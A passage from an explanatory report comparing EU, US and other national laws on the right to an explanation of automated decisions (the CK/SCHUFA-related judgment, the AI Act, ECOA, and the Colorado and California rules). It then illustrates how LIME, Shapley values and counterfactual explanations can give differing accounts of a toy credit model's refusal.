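The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of the scores that the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the agency was telling the truth. The Vienna court had reason to doubt that it was. The agency had told CK that her credit standing was very good, yet the profile behind the refusal treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The court reasoned that a right to information would be useless if a company could give false answers that nobody could detect. It asked the Court of Justice how much CK was entitled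 to know.

In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The explanation must cover both how the automated mechanism works and how it produced the result in the person's own case. The Court compared the language versions of the regulation and found that "meaningful" can mean useful, relevant, important or intelligible, senses it treated as complementary. It then relied on the provision's purpose, much as Selbst and Powles had done. People receive this information mainly so that they can express their views and contest the decision, and they cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court used Recital 71 to support this reading of Article 15, so it no longer mattered much that the recital is not binding.

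The controller must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The description must be concise, intelligible and easy to obtain, and the person must be able to understand which of her data the system used. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must also be able to understand how the system used them. The system's complexity does not excuse the controller from giving this explanation.

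A company cannot simply send the person its algorithm. The Court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. A bank could therefore send its customer all the weights of a deep network and still break the law. The Court also cited official guidance that the GDPR does not necessarily require companies to disclose the full algorithm.

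The Court of Justice suggested, without going through the expert's list item by item, that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, had proposed in 2017 as a way to help people without explaining an algorithm's internal workings. Whether technical methods can produce such statements reliably is a separate question. In CK's case, the statement might have been that she would have passed if she had been ten years older or had lived at another address. This would be of little use to her as advice, but it could be very useful as grounds for a challenge, because it would show that the agency had judged her by her age or neighbourhood and not by whether she paid her bills.

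The judgment did not require the agency to let CK verify its explanation herself against other people's scores, as the expert had recommended it should. She can use her general right of access to obtain the profile the agency actually produced about her and check the personal data in it. If that profile differs from the result she was first given, the agency must explain how it arrived at the actual profile. For anything that depends on other people's data, she has to rely on an authority or a court.

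Austrian law generally denied a person access to information if disclosure would compromise a business secret. The Court held that a member state cannot decide the matter in advance. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The company can no longer rule on its own claim of secrecy, although the authority or court may still accept that claim.

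The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the dispute to the national court, so the case went back to Vienna for a decision on what the agency had to disclose. By then, more than five years had passed since CK won her final judgment. Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for that long, and the ruling matters mostly for what other companies must now do when someone asks for an explanation.

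### Rights that cover partly automated decisions

All of this applies only when a decision is solely automated. If a loan officer seriously considers a score together with other evidence, the GDPR gives the applicant no clear right to an explanation of the score. Three newer laws also cover some decisions that are only partly automated.

The new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, covers consumer loans of up to €100,000. Article 18(8) gives a consumer rights whenever a lender's assessment of her creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data, however much a human contributed. She can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. The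 lender must tell her about these rights.

The directive's trigger is wider than the GDPR's, but the directive covers only credit. Its definition of credit excludes services that a consumer pays for in instalments for as long as she receives them, so it probably would not cover CK's phone contract. Anyone in her position today would still have to rely on the GDPR.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, covers more than credit decisions. It applies when a deployer, the organisation using a system, bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The list includes systems for screening job applicants, scoring credit, assessing claims for public benefits and evaluating students. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she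 can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

That wording differs usefully from the GDPR's. Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant after reading her CV and an AI system's ranking. Under Article 86, the employer has to explain how the ranking entered into the decision and the main reasons for the decision, including the recruiter's part in it. It is less clear that the employer must explain how the system arrived at the ranking, which the GDPR right would cover if the decision had been solely automated.

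Article 86 also applies only to the extent that EU law does not provide the right elsewhere. For a fully automated loan refusal, the applicant would look first to the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive. The rejected job applicant can rely on neither, so Article 86 applies. The phrase "to the extent" leaves some room for argument when another law provides only part of the explanation. A person with a GDPR right to learn the logic of a score might still use Article 86 to ask what role the score played in a decision, if the GDPR answer left that out.

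| Provision | What triggers it | What the person can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score on which a third party draws strongly | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | An explanation of the assessment, a chance to give her view, and a review |
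| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with significant effects that she considers harmful | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | A decision that an automated system takes or supports on a digital labour platform | An explanation, written reasons for serious measures, and a review |

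There is some doubt about whether Article 86 applies yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment to the AI Act that came into force in late July postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The Commission's draft of the amendment delayed the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the main duties of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the delay does not cover it directly. But a deployer could argue that the article protects people only against "high-risk" systems, and that the rule making a listed system high-risk has no effect until December 2027. The literal reading, on which Article 86 already applies, favours the applicant, but she would be unwise to rely on that article alone until a court settles the point.

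The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, lets people who find work through apps such as Uber ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported. The platform must give written reasons when it suspends an account or refuses payment, and a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account.

### The Uber cases

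Drivers had already used the GDPR to win disclosure orders against ride-hailing companies. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes 2023 rulings by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. In one case, six Uber drivers wanted to know how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. Drivers for Ola, an Indian competitor, brought a similar claim. The court ordered both companies to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about certain automated systems.

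In a related case, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to deactivate their accounts after its systems had flagged possible fraud. The court had to decide whether humans had been meaningfully involved. It found that Uber had not proved this for three of the drivers, because the company had not heard them and had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. Having an employee approve whatever the system recommends therefore does not take a decision outside Article 22.

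In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over similar conduct. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. A French human rights group took the complaints to the French regulator, but the Dutch authority handled them because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. The authority found that Uber's systems temporarily deactivated accounts when they suspected fraud or when customer ratings fell too low, and permanently deactivated them when ratings stayed low. Deactivated drivers lost their income from Uber. Uber has stopped the practice and has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

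The fine is based on Article 22, which restricts fully automated decisions, and Article 13, which requires companies to tell people about them in advance. It does not penalise Uber for giving a poor explanation to a driver who asked for one. A regulator can establish that no human took part in a decision, or that a privacy notice left something out, without judging whether an explanation was good enough. The right to an explanation may well be the hardest right in this area to enforce with fines.

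### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Two of the proposed changes directly concern these cases.

At present, people need not say why they are requesting access to their data. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that a German patient could demand a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a claim against his dentist. The Commission has proposed letting a controller refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The law firm Loyens & Loeff points out in *The Digital Omnibus* that the proposal would also lower the burden of proof, since the controller would need only "reasonable grounds" for considering a request excessive.

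The other change concerns the contract exception in Article 22, which allows an automated decision that is "necessary" for a contract. At present, an equally effective human alternative can count against necessity. The Commission would apply the exception whether or not a human could have taken the decision. It would also reword the article to list the conditions under which such decisions are allowed, instead of stating a right not to be subject to them.

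There is a reasonable case for both changes. Some people misuse access requests. The draft recitals describe individuals who try to provoke a refusal so they can claim compensation, or who offer to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. As for Article 22, humans could make almost any decision that a machine now makes, given enough staff and time. If that possibility made automation unnecessary, the contract exception would hardly ever apply, and an online lender would need consent before it could offer an instant answer. The Commission estimates that the package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, though Turki notes that the Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment.

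Opponents fear that companies would use the new grounds against people with honest claims. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argues that the change to access rights would weaken a central tool for uncovering unlawful processing and discrimination. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, similarly objects to limiting requests to data protection purposes. That limit is also hard to apply to automated decisions. For example, CK wanted to know why she had been refused a phone contract, and a company could describe that as a consumer dispute just as easily as a data protection matter.

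Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas Le Bonniec applied the proposal to four past workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola, in a study for the European Trade Union Institute. According to Turki, they concluded that the drivers would have found it harder to succeed. Uber could have objected that the drivers were collecting evidence for an employment dispute, and could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with them. The researchers work from a trade union perspective, and nobody can know how a court would have ruled under the proposal. But their conclusion about access requests follows fairly directly from the Commission's wording, because the drivers did use their data to support claims about their work.

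The duty to explain would remain under the Article 22 change. A company relying on the contract exception would also still have to offer human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. If more decisions became fully automated, more people would qualify for a GDPR explanation, but they would lose the assurance that a person had considered their case before the decision was made. EDRi expects automated decisions to become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

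The Council of the EU, in which the member states' governments negotiate, retreated from much of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. By April, part of the change had returned in a recital. The Council of the EU's explanatory note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes a text that kept the existing right and its limited exceptions, but with a recital stating that a decision could be necessary for a contract even if automation was not the only way to take it. This recital could also matter, since a recital helped to establish the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

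A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, replaced the purpose test for access requests with a test of "abusive intention", which the controller would have to demonstrate. This would help a worker who wants her data as evidence, since wanting evidence is not in itself abusive. But one of the draft's examples of abuse is a request intended "to adversely affect a judicial procedure", and an employer facing a lawsuit could try to argue that this covers an ordinary search for evidence.

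Supporters of reform thought that the Council had conceded too much. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, complained that the package had moved in entirely the wrong direction. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objected to cutting the binding text and expanding the recitals, which in its view hands more power to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary.

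These were working drafts, and the member states did not agree on a negotiating position until 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. The German objections he describes concerned cookie rules and the missing impact assessment, not automated decisions. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 and can then begin negotiating the final text with the member states. Until those negotiations finish, the GDPR applies as the Court of Justice interpreted it in CK's case.

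## What do the United States and other countries require?

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1976. Unlike the GDPR right, this duty applies whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision, so applicants don't have to show that it was automated. But the duty covers only credit. The United States has no general federal right to an explanation of an automated decision, so people who are refused a job, a home or an insurance policy must rely on narrower federal rules or on state law.

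### What a lender must tell a refused applicant

A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must send an adverse-action notice with either the specific reasons or a statement that the applicant can ask for them. It must also do this when it closes a customer's account, worsens the account's terms or refuses a request for a higher limit. Applicants who are approved but given a disappointing limit generally get no reasons, as the Apple Card customers discovered.

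The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, publishes the official commentary on these notices. Under its *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without saying that she moved too recently or how long she would have had to stay. CK, the Austrian woman refused a phone contract, won a right to a considerably fuller explanation.

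Even with a simple scorecard, a lender has some choice over which reasons to report. The applicant in the earlier example scored 20 points for length of employment and 40 for income. Compared with the average for all applicants, she fell furthest short on employment, so the lender could report that as the principal reason. Under the commentary, the lender may instead compare her with applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose those applicants averaged 22 points for employment and 50 for income. She would then fall short by 2 points on employment and 10 on income, making income the principal reason. Both notices would be lawful, but the first would give her a reason to stay in her job and the second a reason to look for a better-paid one.

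Some lenders combine a score with human judgement, and their reasons for refusing an applicant must come from the stage that she failed. If her score falls in a grey area and a loan officer refuses her after reading the file, the notice must give reasons from both stages.

When a lender relies on a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) separately requires it to disclose any credit score it used, along with up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries. This partly addresses the problem in the SCHUFA case, where the bank did not know how the agency had calculated the score. But a list of what lowered the score does not satisfy the ECOA, because the lender may have refused the loan for other reasons. The FCRA also covers employers, landlords and insurers who act on such reports.

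An applicant's rights can therefore depend on where the lender got its information. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of rental history. If a credit bureau supplied the record, the applicant can get her file from the bureau and dispute it, but if she gave the record to the lender herself, she has only the reasons for denial that the ECOA requires the lender to provide.

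### Lenders that do not understand their own models

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model was no defence. Some lenders had turned to post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. The agency warned in a footnote that these only approximate the model. Lenders had to be able to check that the approximation was accurate, which might not be possible with less interpretable models.

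A second CFPB circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), bars lenders from giving vague reasons or simply ticking the closest item on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably be unlawful, even if the lender regarded the profession as a guide to future income. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would have to name, for example, the type of shop. In 2008, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had reduced customers' credit because they used pawn shops and nightclubs, among other businesses.

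The agency had good reason to insist on this precision, because a lender does not have to explain why a factor matters. A customer can therefore object to an odd factor only if the notice names it.

### What still binds lenders

On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with 65 other guidance documents. In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the agency's acting director, Russell Vought, wrote that it would issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting enforcement to what statutes required. He claimed that many of the documents misinterpreted the law, but did not identify any error in either circular.

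Lenders still have a duty to give reasons despite the withdrawal. By their own terms, the circulars imposed no legal requirements, and their essential points rested on the ECOA, Regulation B and the official commentary, which remain in force. Regulation B has no exemption for complex models, and a statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is still insufficient under it. A lender could now argue in court that the CFPB had read these rules too strictly, for example on how much detail "purchasing history" needs, but it would have a much harder time arguing that an opaque model excuses inaccurate reasons.

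Enforcement has changed more than the law. The agency that used to lead enforcement is now less likely to act against lenders, but other federal regulators and state attorneys general still can, and applicants can still sue for damages.

In April 2026, the CFPB also removed the "effects test" for discrimination from Regulation B, arguing that the ECOA does not provide for it. Under this test, a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because of its disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantaged a protected group without adequate business justification. The change took effect on 21 July. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* replies that courts, regulators and Congress had accepted the test for half a century. The center's lawyers also represent the plaintiffs in one of two lawsuits against the rule, which Rouzer describes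 in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

The rule did not change adverse-action notices, but it removed a protection that notices about individual decisions cannot replace. A statistical disparity alone no longer breaches the ECOA, and someone would have to prove that the lender intended to discriminate. State law can fill part of the gap. According to the NCLC, the New York department that investigated the Apple Card has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may still violate New York law.

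The CFPB also removed the reasons for refusals from the data that lenders must report to regulators on small-business loans, in a rule of May 2026 (*12 CFR Part 1002*).

### Colorado's replacement law

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American statute on AI in consequential decisions, but replaced it before it took effect. The old law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) identifies risk management programmes and annual impact assessments as two of the old law's most burdensome requirements. The legislature dropped both. The new law concentrates on telling people about automated decisions and letting them ask for a review.

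Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services. Several of these sectors have exemptions, and most health-care providers and many insurers have few or no duties under the law. The law applies when an automated system's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. It can therefore cover a decision even when a human makes the final choice.

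The deployer must give notice before it uses the system, and a prominent link or sign is enough. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the role the system played. It must also tell the person how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. They can correct factual errors in the data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. They can also ask for "meaningful human review", which the deployer must provide to the extent "commercially reasonable".

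The new law requires less explanation than the 2024 law, which would have entitled a person to the principal reasons for an adverse decision. The new text requires only a description of the system's role. Suppose an employer's software ranks a job applicant 212th and a recruiter interviews the top 50. The employer could comply by telling her this, without explaining why she ranked so low. If she obtains a review, the reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the ranking, but the statute does not expressly entitle her to the same information. Federal law already entitles a refused borrower to reasons, and a lender can combine that notice with the one required by the new law if the result meets both sets of requirements.

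Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the law in its first financial year, assuming the work would take less than half of one full-time employee's time. Unless the department finds more staff, many people will probably depend on companies to comply voluntarily.

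The statute left much of the detail to the attorney general, whose department has now adopted rules. They define loan servicing and debt collection as financial services and set out when a company can decline a request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). During the consultation, the privacy group EPIC and its allies asked for stronger rules. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve more months to comply, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The department had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber objected that the promise would not bind the department later.

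### California's opt-out

California's rules on automated decision-making technology also apply from 1 January 2027. The state's privacy agency wrote them under the California Consumer Privacy Act, and they cover significant decisions about financial services, housing, education, employment and health care. The technology must replace or substantially replace human decision-making, which is a narrower condition than in Colorado's law. A company falls outside the rules if the person making the decision can interpret the output, analyses it and other relevant information before deciding, and has the authority to change the decision.

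Where the rules apply, they give people more rights than Colorado's law does. Before using the technology, the business must explain its purpose, how it works and what happens to those who opt out. The business must let people opt out unless it lets them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Some decisions about admissions, hiring and allocating work are also exempt from the opt-out requirement. If a person asks, the business must tell her enough about the system's logic for her to understand how it processed her data to produce its output about her. This is close to what the Court of Justice required in CK's case.

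Fewer people will be able to use these rights than the list of decisions suggests. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) observes in *A view from DC* that limits in the underlying privacy act may exclude many systems. The act covers only for-profit businesses above certain thresholds and exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law governs. A Californian whose bank refuses her a loan will therefore usually have to rely on the ECOA notice.

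### Can federal law override the states?

Acting within its powers, Congress can override state laws, and a federal court can strike them down if they conflict with federal law or the Constitution. The president cannot repeal them by executive order. In a December 2025 order, the Trump administration instead directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination by name.

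That ban was already on hold when Colorado replaced it. The AI company xAI had challenged the 2024 law, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the attorney general also confirmed he would not enforce the law while its replacement was pending. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay the new law too (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026), but it is still due to take effect in January.

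The replacement is a less obvious target because it drops the duty to prevent discrimination that the president attacked in his order. A company could still argue that compulsory notices violate its freedom of speech, or that the FCRA overrides state rules about credit reports. In 2022, the CFPB published an interpretation that the FCRA left states considerable room to legislate, but it later withdrew the interpretation along with the circulars.

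### Four other models

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced the old Article 22 in February 2026. A company can now make a significant decision without meaningful human involvement and without showing that the person consented, that a contract made it necessary or that a law authorised it. Similar conditions now apply only to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For every significant automated decision, the company must tell the person about it, let her comment, provide human intervention on request and let her contest the result.

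This goes further than the European Commission's proposal for the EU. The UK also kept the right of access to "meaningful information about the logic involved", the wording that the Court of Justice interpreted in CK's case. Because that judgment came after Brexit, British courts may take it into account but do not have to follow it.

Australia's new rules require only general transparency. From 10 December 2026, an organisation's privacy policy must state what kinds of personal information its computer programs use in significant decisions, which kinds of decisions the programs make alone, and which they substantially help to make. HopgoodGanim's *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that this requirement can cover a spreadsheet with automated formulas and applies to favourable decisions as well as refusals. The rules do not create a general right to human review or entitle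 a refused applicant to an explanation of her own case, although she may learn from the policy that a program was involved.

Canada's 2019 directive on automated decision-making binds most federal departments but not private companies. A department must assess a system's likely impact before using it and publish the result. The department's duties increase with the impact. For a high-impact decision, a human must make the final choice. If the decision is a refusal, the department must explain the system's role, the data and criteria it used and the main factors behind the decision. The directive also requires a justification of the decision, which few of the other rules do. Because the directive is an internal government policy, a person who wants to overturn a decision must appeal through the ordinary routes.

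South Korea's data protection law has let people demand an explanation of fully automated decisions since March 2024. They can also refuse such a decision if it significantly affects their rights or duties, unless it rests on consent, a contract or a statute. A broader AI law, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer high-impact AI to plan how they will explain its results and the main criteria behind them, but only as far as this is technically feasible. By contrast, under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a lender that cannot give accurate reasons breaks the law, however difficult its model is to explain. The Korean standard is more realistic for large networks, but it gives companies less reason to choose systems they can explain, because they have to explain less about a system that is poorly understood.

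| Rule | Trigger | Who receives the information | What they learn | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: ECOA | Refusal of credit or worse terms on an account, automated or not | The applicant or borrower | Specific principal reasons | Lawsuit or regulator |
| US: FCRA | Adverse decision based on a credit bureau's report | The affected person | Any score used and the key factors that lowered it | Dispute with the bureau, lawsuit or regulator |
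| Colorado | Automated output materially influences a decision in a listed field | The affected person | Notice beforehand; after an adverse decision, the system's role and how to learn about the data | Correction and human review; attorney general |
| California | Technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making | The affected person | Notice beforehand; logic and outcome on request | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions; state authorities |
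| United Kingdom | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The affected person | Information about the decision; logic on request | Human intervention and a right to contest |
| Australia | Program makes or substantially assists a significant decision | The public, through a privacy policy | Kinds of data and decisions | No general right to human review |
| Canada | Federal department uses a system to make or support a decision | The public and the affected person | Impact assessment; for high-impact refusals, the main factors and a justification | Ordinary appeal routes |
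| South Korea: data protection law | Fully automated decision | The affected person | An explanation on request | Refusal of significant decisions, with exceptions |

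## Can explanation techniques supply what the law asks for?

Most of these laws assume that the organisation behind a decision can say accurately what led to it. The operator of a deep neural network cannot learn this by inspecting the weights, so it usually uses post-hoc explanations. Two common kinds are feature attributions, which assign each input a share of the output, and counterfactual explanations.

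The two-unit network that refused an applicant with an income of €30,000 and a debt of €20,000 is small enough to try these methods on by hand. She scored −1 and needed 1. The explanations below are all accurate, but a bank could use them to tell her quite different things.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Ribeiro and two colleagues proposed in 2016, rests on the idea that even a complicated function looks almost straight from close up. A program invents applicants who resemble the real one, runs the model on each of them and fits a simple formula to the results:

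g(x) = w0 + w1·x1 + w2·x2

LIME chooses the weights that minimize the sum of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² over a set of invented applicants. For each invented applicant z, f(z) is the model's score, g(z) is the score from a simple linear approximation, and π(z) gives more influence to applicants closer to the real one. The explanation consists of w1 and w2, the approximation's slopes for income and debt.

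Both units stay on for anyone whose income and debt are very close to the refused applicant's, so the network reduces to x1 − 3·x2 + 2. LIME would therefore give slopes of +1 for income and −3 for debt. Near her, an extra €10,000 of debt lowers the network's output three times as much as an extra €10,000 of income raises it.

The result depends on how widely the program samples. Suppose it generates only four applicants, who earn €10,000 or €50,000 and owe nothing or €40,000, and weights them equally. The best-fitting slopes are then about +0.6 and −2.1, because the line averages over regions where the network behaves differently. The developer chooses the neighbourhood's width, and no setting is correct for every purpose.

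### Shapley values

The economist Lloyd Shapley devised his values in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. Applied to a model, the inputs are the team and the score is what they divide. The method needs a baseline, such as another applicant, and explains the difference between the two scores. It starts with the baseline's data, switches the inputs one at a time to the refused applicant's values, and records how much the score moves at each step. Because the order can matter, it averages over all possible orders. The share of input i is:

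φi = sum over S of [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S is a set of inputs that have already switched, v(S) is the score at that point, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and n is the total number of inputs. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

One possible baseline is a person who earns €40,000, owes €10,000 and has a score of 3. Switching income first lowers the score to 2, and then switching debt lowers it to −1. In the other order, switching debt lowers the score from 3 to 0, and switching income lowers it to −1. Either way, income accounts for −1 and debt for −3. The table shows the same calculation for two other people whom the bank would also have approved.

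| Baseline applicant | Baseline score | Share of income | Share of debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns €40,000, owes €10,000 | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| Earns €60,000, owes €20,000 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| Earns €10,000, owes nothing | 1 | +1.5 | −3.5 |

In each row, the shares add up exactly to the gap between the two applicants. But debt accounts for most of the gap in the first row and none of it in the second, where both applicants owe the same amount. In the third, the refused applicant's income counts in her favour.

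With many inputs, there are too many orders to try, so practitioners estimate the values with SHAP, a method published in 2017. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted approach of its kind. SHAP usually averages over a set of baseline cases instead of using one person, but somebody still has to choose the set. American lenders already make a similar choice when they pick the comparison group for a scorecard.

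### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation looks for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. For the refused applicant x, a program searches for an alternative x′ that solves:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 1

where d measures the distance between the two. If only her income changes, she needs €20,000 more. If only her debt changes, she needs to owe about €6,667 less. She would also have succeeded by earning €5,000 more and owing €5,000 less.

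Which change is smallest depends on d. If d is the total number of euros that change, the answer is to owe €6,667 less. If d is straight-line distance, the answer is to earn €2,000 more and owe €6,000 less. If the developer thinks a euro of debt is more than three times as hard to change as a euro of income, and d is a sum weighted accordingly, the answer is to earn €20,000 more.

So the bank can choose among several true explanations. If it does not want to discuss how heavily it penalises debt, it can compare her with the person who earns €60,000 and truthfully tell her that income accounts for the whole gap. She might then spend years looking for a better-paid job when paying off a third of her debt would have been enough. A court could object that such a letter does not describe the procedure the bank applied, but the court could not detect the problem from the letter alone.

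### Disagreement and opposed interests

In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that popular attribution methods often gave conflicting accounts of the same output, which they called "the disagreement problem". The practitioners they studied mostly resolved the conflicts with ad hoc rules of thumb. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues still knew of no established way to resolve them. They also point out that nobody can guarantee that LIME or SHAP describes the model correctly, because both work from samples. Some methods give different explanations for the same input on different runs. Methods that look inside a network can also produce conflicting explanations, as Li and Subramani's circuits showed.

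Such disagreement can arise because the methods show different things or because their estimates contain errors. The toy network has no sampling error, so only the first cause applies there. LIME's slopes describe the effect of a small change, Shapley values compare the applicant with somebody else, and a counterfactual identifies a way over the threshold. A legislator could settle this kind of disagreement by specifying what an explanation must show, for example by prescribing a baseline. Estimation errors are a technical problem that better drafting would not remove.

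Sebastian Bordt and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and a lawyer, went further in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), concluding that post-hoc methods are unsuitable for achieving the transparency that the law seeks. They argued that people mostly demand explanations when their interests conflict with those of the party explaining. For example, an applicant refused by a bank may want grounds to challenge a decision that the bank considers closed. A realistic model allows so many explanations that the bank can choose one that suits it, and the applicant has no standard by which to show that the bank should have given a different one. The researchers concluded that other mechanisms would often serve the law's aims better.

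The toy example supports their claim about how much choice the bank has. Their conclusion is strongest when only the bank can run the model and it picks both the explanation method and the settings. If a regulator fixes the baseline, or the applicant can ask what would have happened with a smaller debt, the bank loses much of its freedom to choose. In some uses the interests do not conflict, such as when a bank's own staff check a model for faults.

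### Changing the outcome or challenging it

If an applicant accepts that a bank was right to refuse her, she may want an explanation of how to qualify next time, which researchers call recourse. If she thinks the bank was wrong, she may want an explanation that helps her get the decision reversed, which requires contestability. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that technical research has concentrated on recourse and has never defined contestability precisely enough to build tools for it.

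Their definitions hold a decision-maker to its own principles. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so a refusal is *normatively* incorrect if the applicant would in fact have repaid. Since the bank cannot see the future, it sets a threshold for risk, written τ, and means to approve an applicant with data x if:

P(repays | x) > τ

Suppose a bank requires an 80% chance of repayment. Refusing an applicant is *epistemically* incorrect if her true data put her above that threshold. If her data imply a 75% chance but she would have repaid, the refusal is epistemically correct but normatively incorrect. The bank has only a model's estimate of the true probability, based on data that may contain mistakes.

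Below these two levels, the researchers place two weaker findings that concern other people with similar data.

| Level | What the applicant can show | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank misjudged whether she would repay | Evidence the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true data did not warrant a refusal | Wrong data, or conflict among equally good models |
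| Somewhere contestability | The bank would decide wrongly about someone similar | A counterfactual that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for someone similar | A LIME slope that conflicts with a sound intuition |

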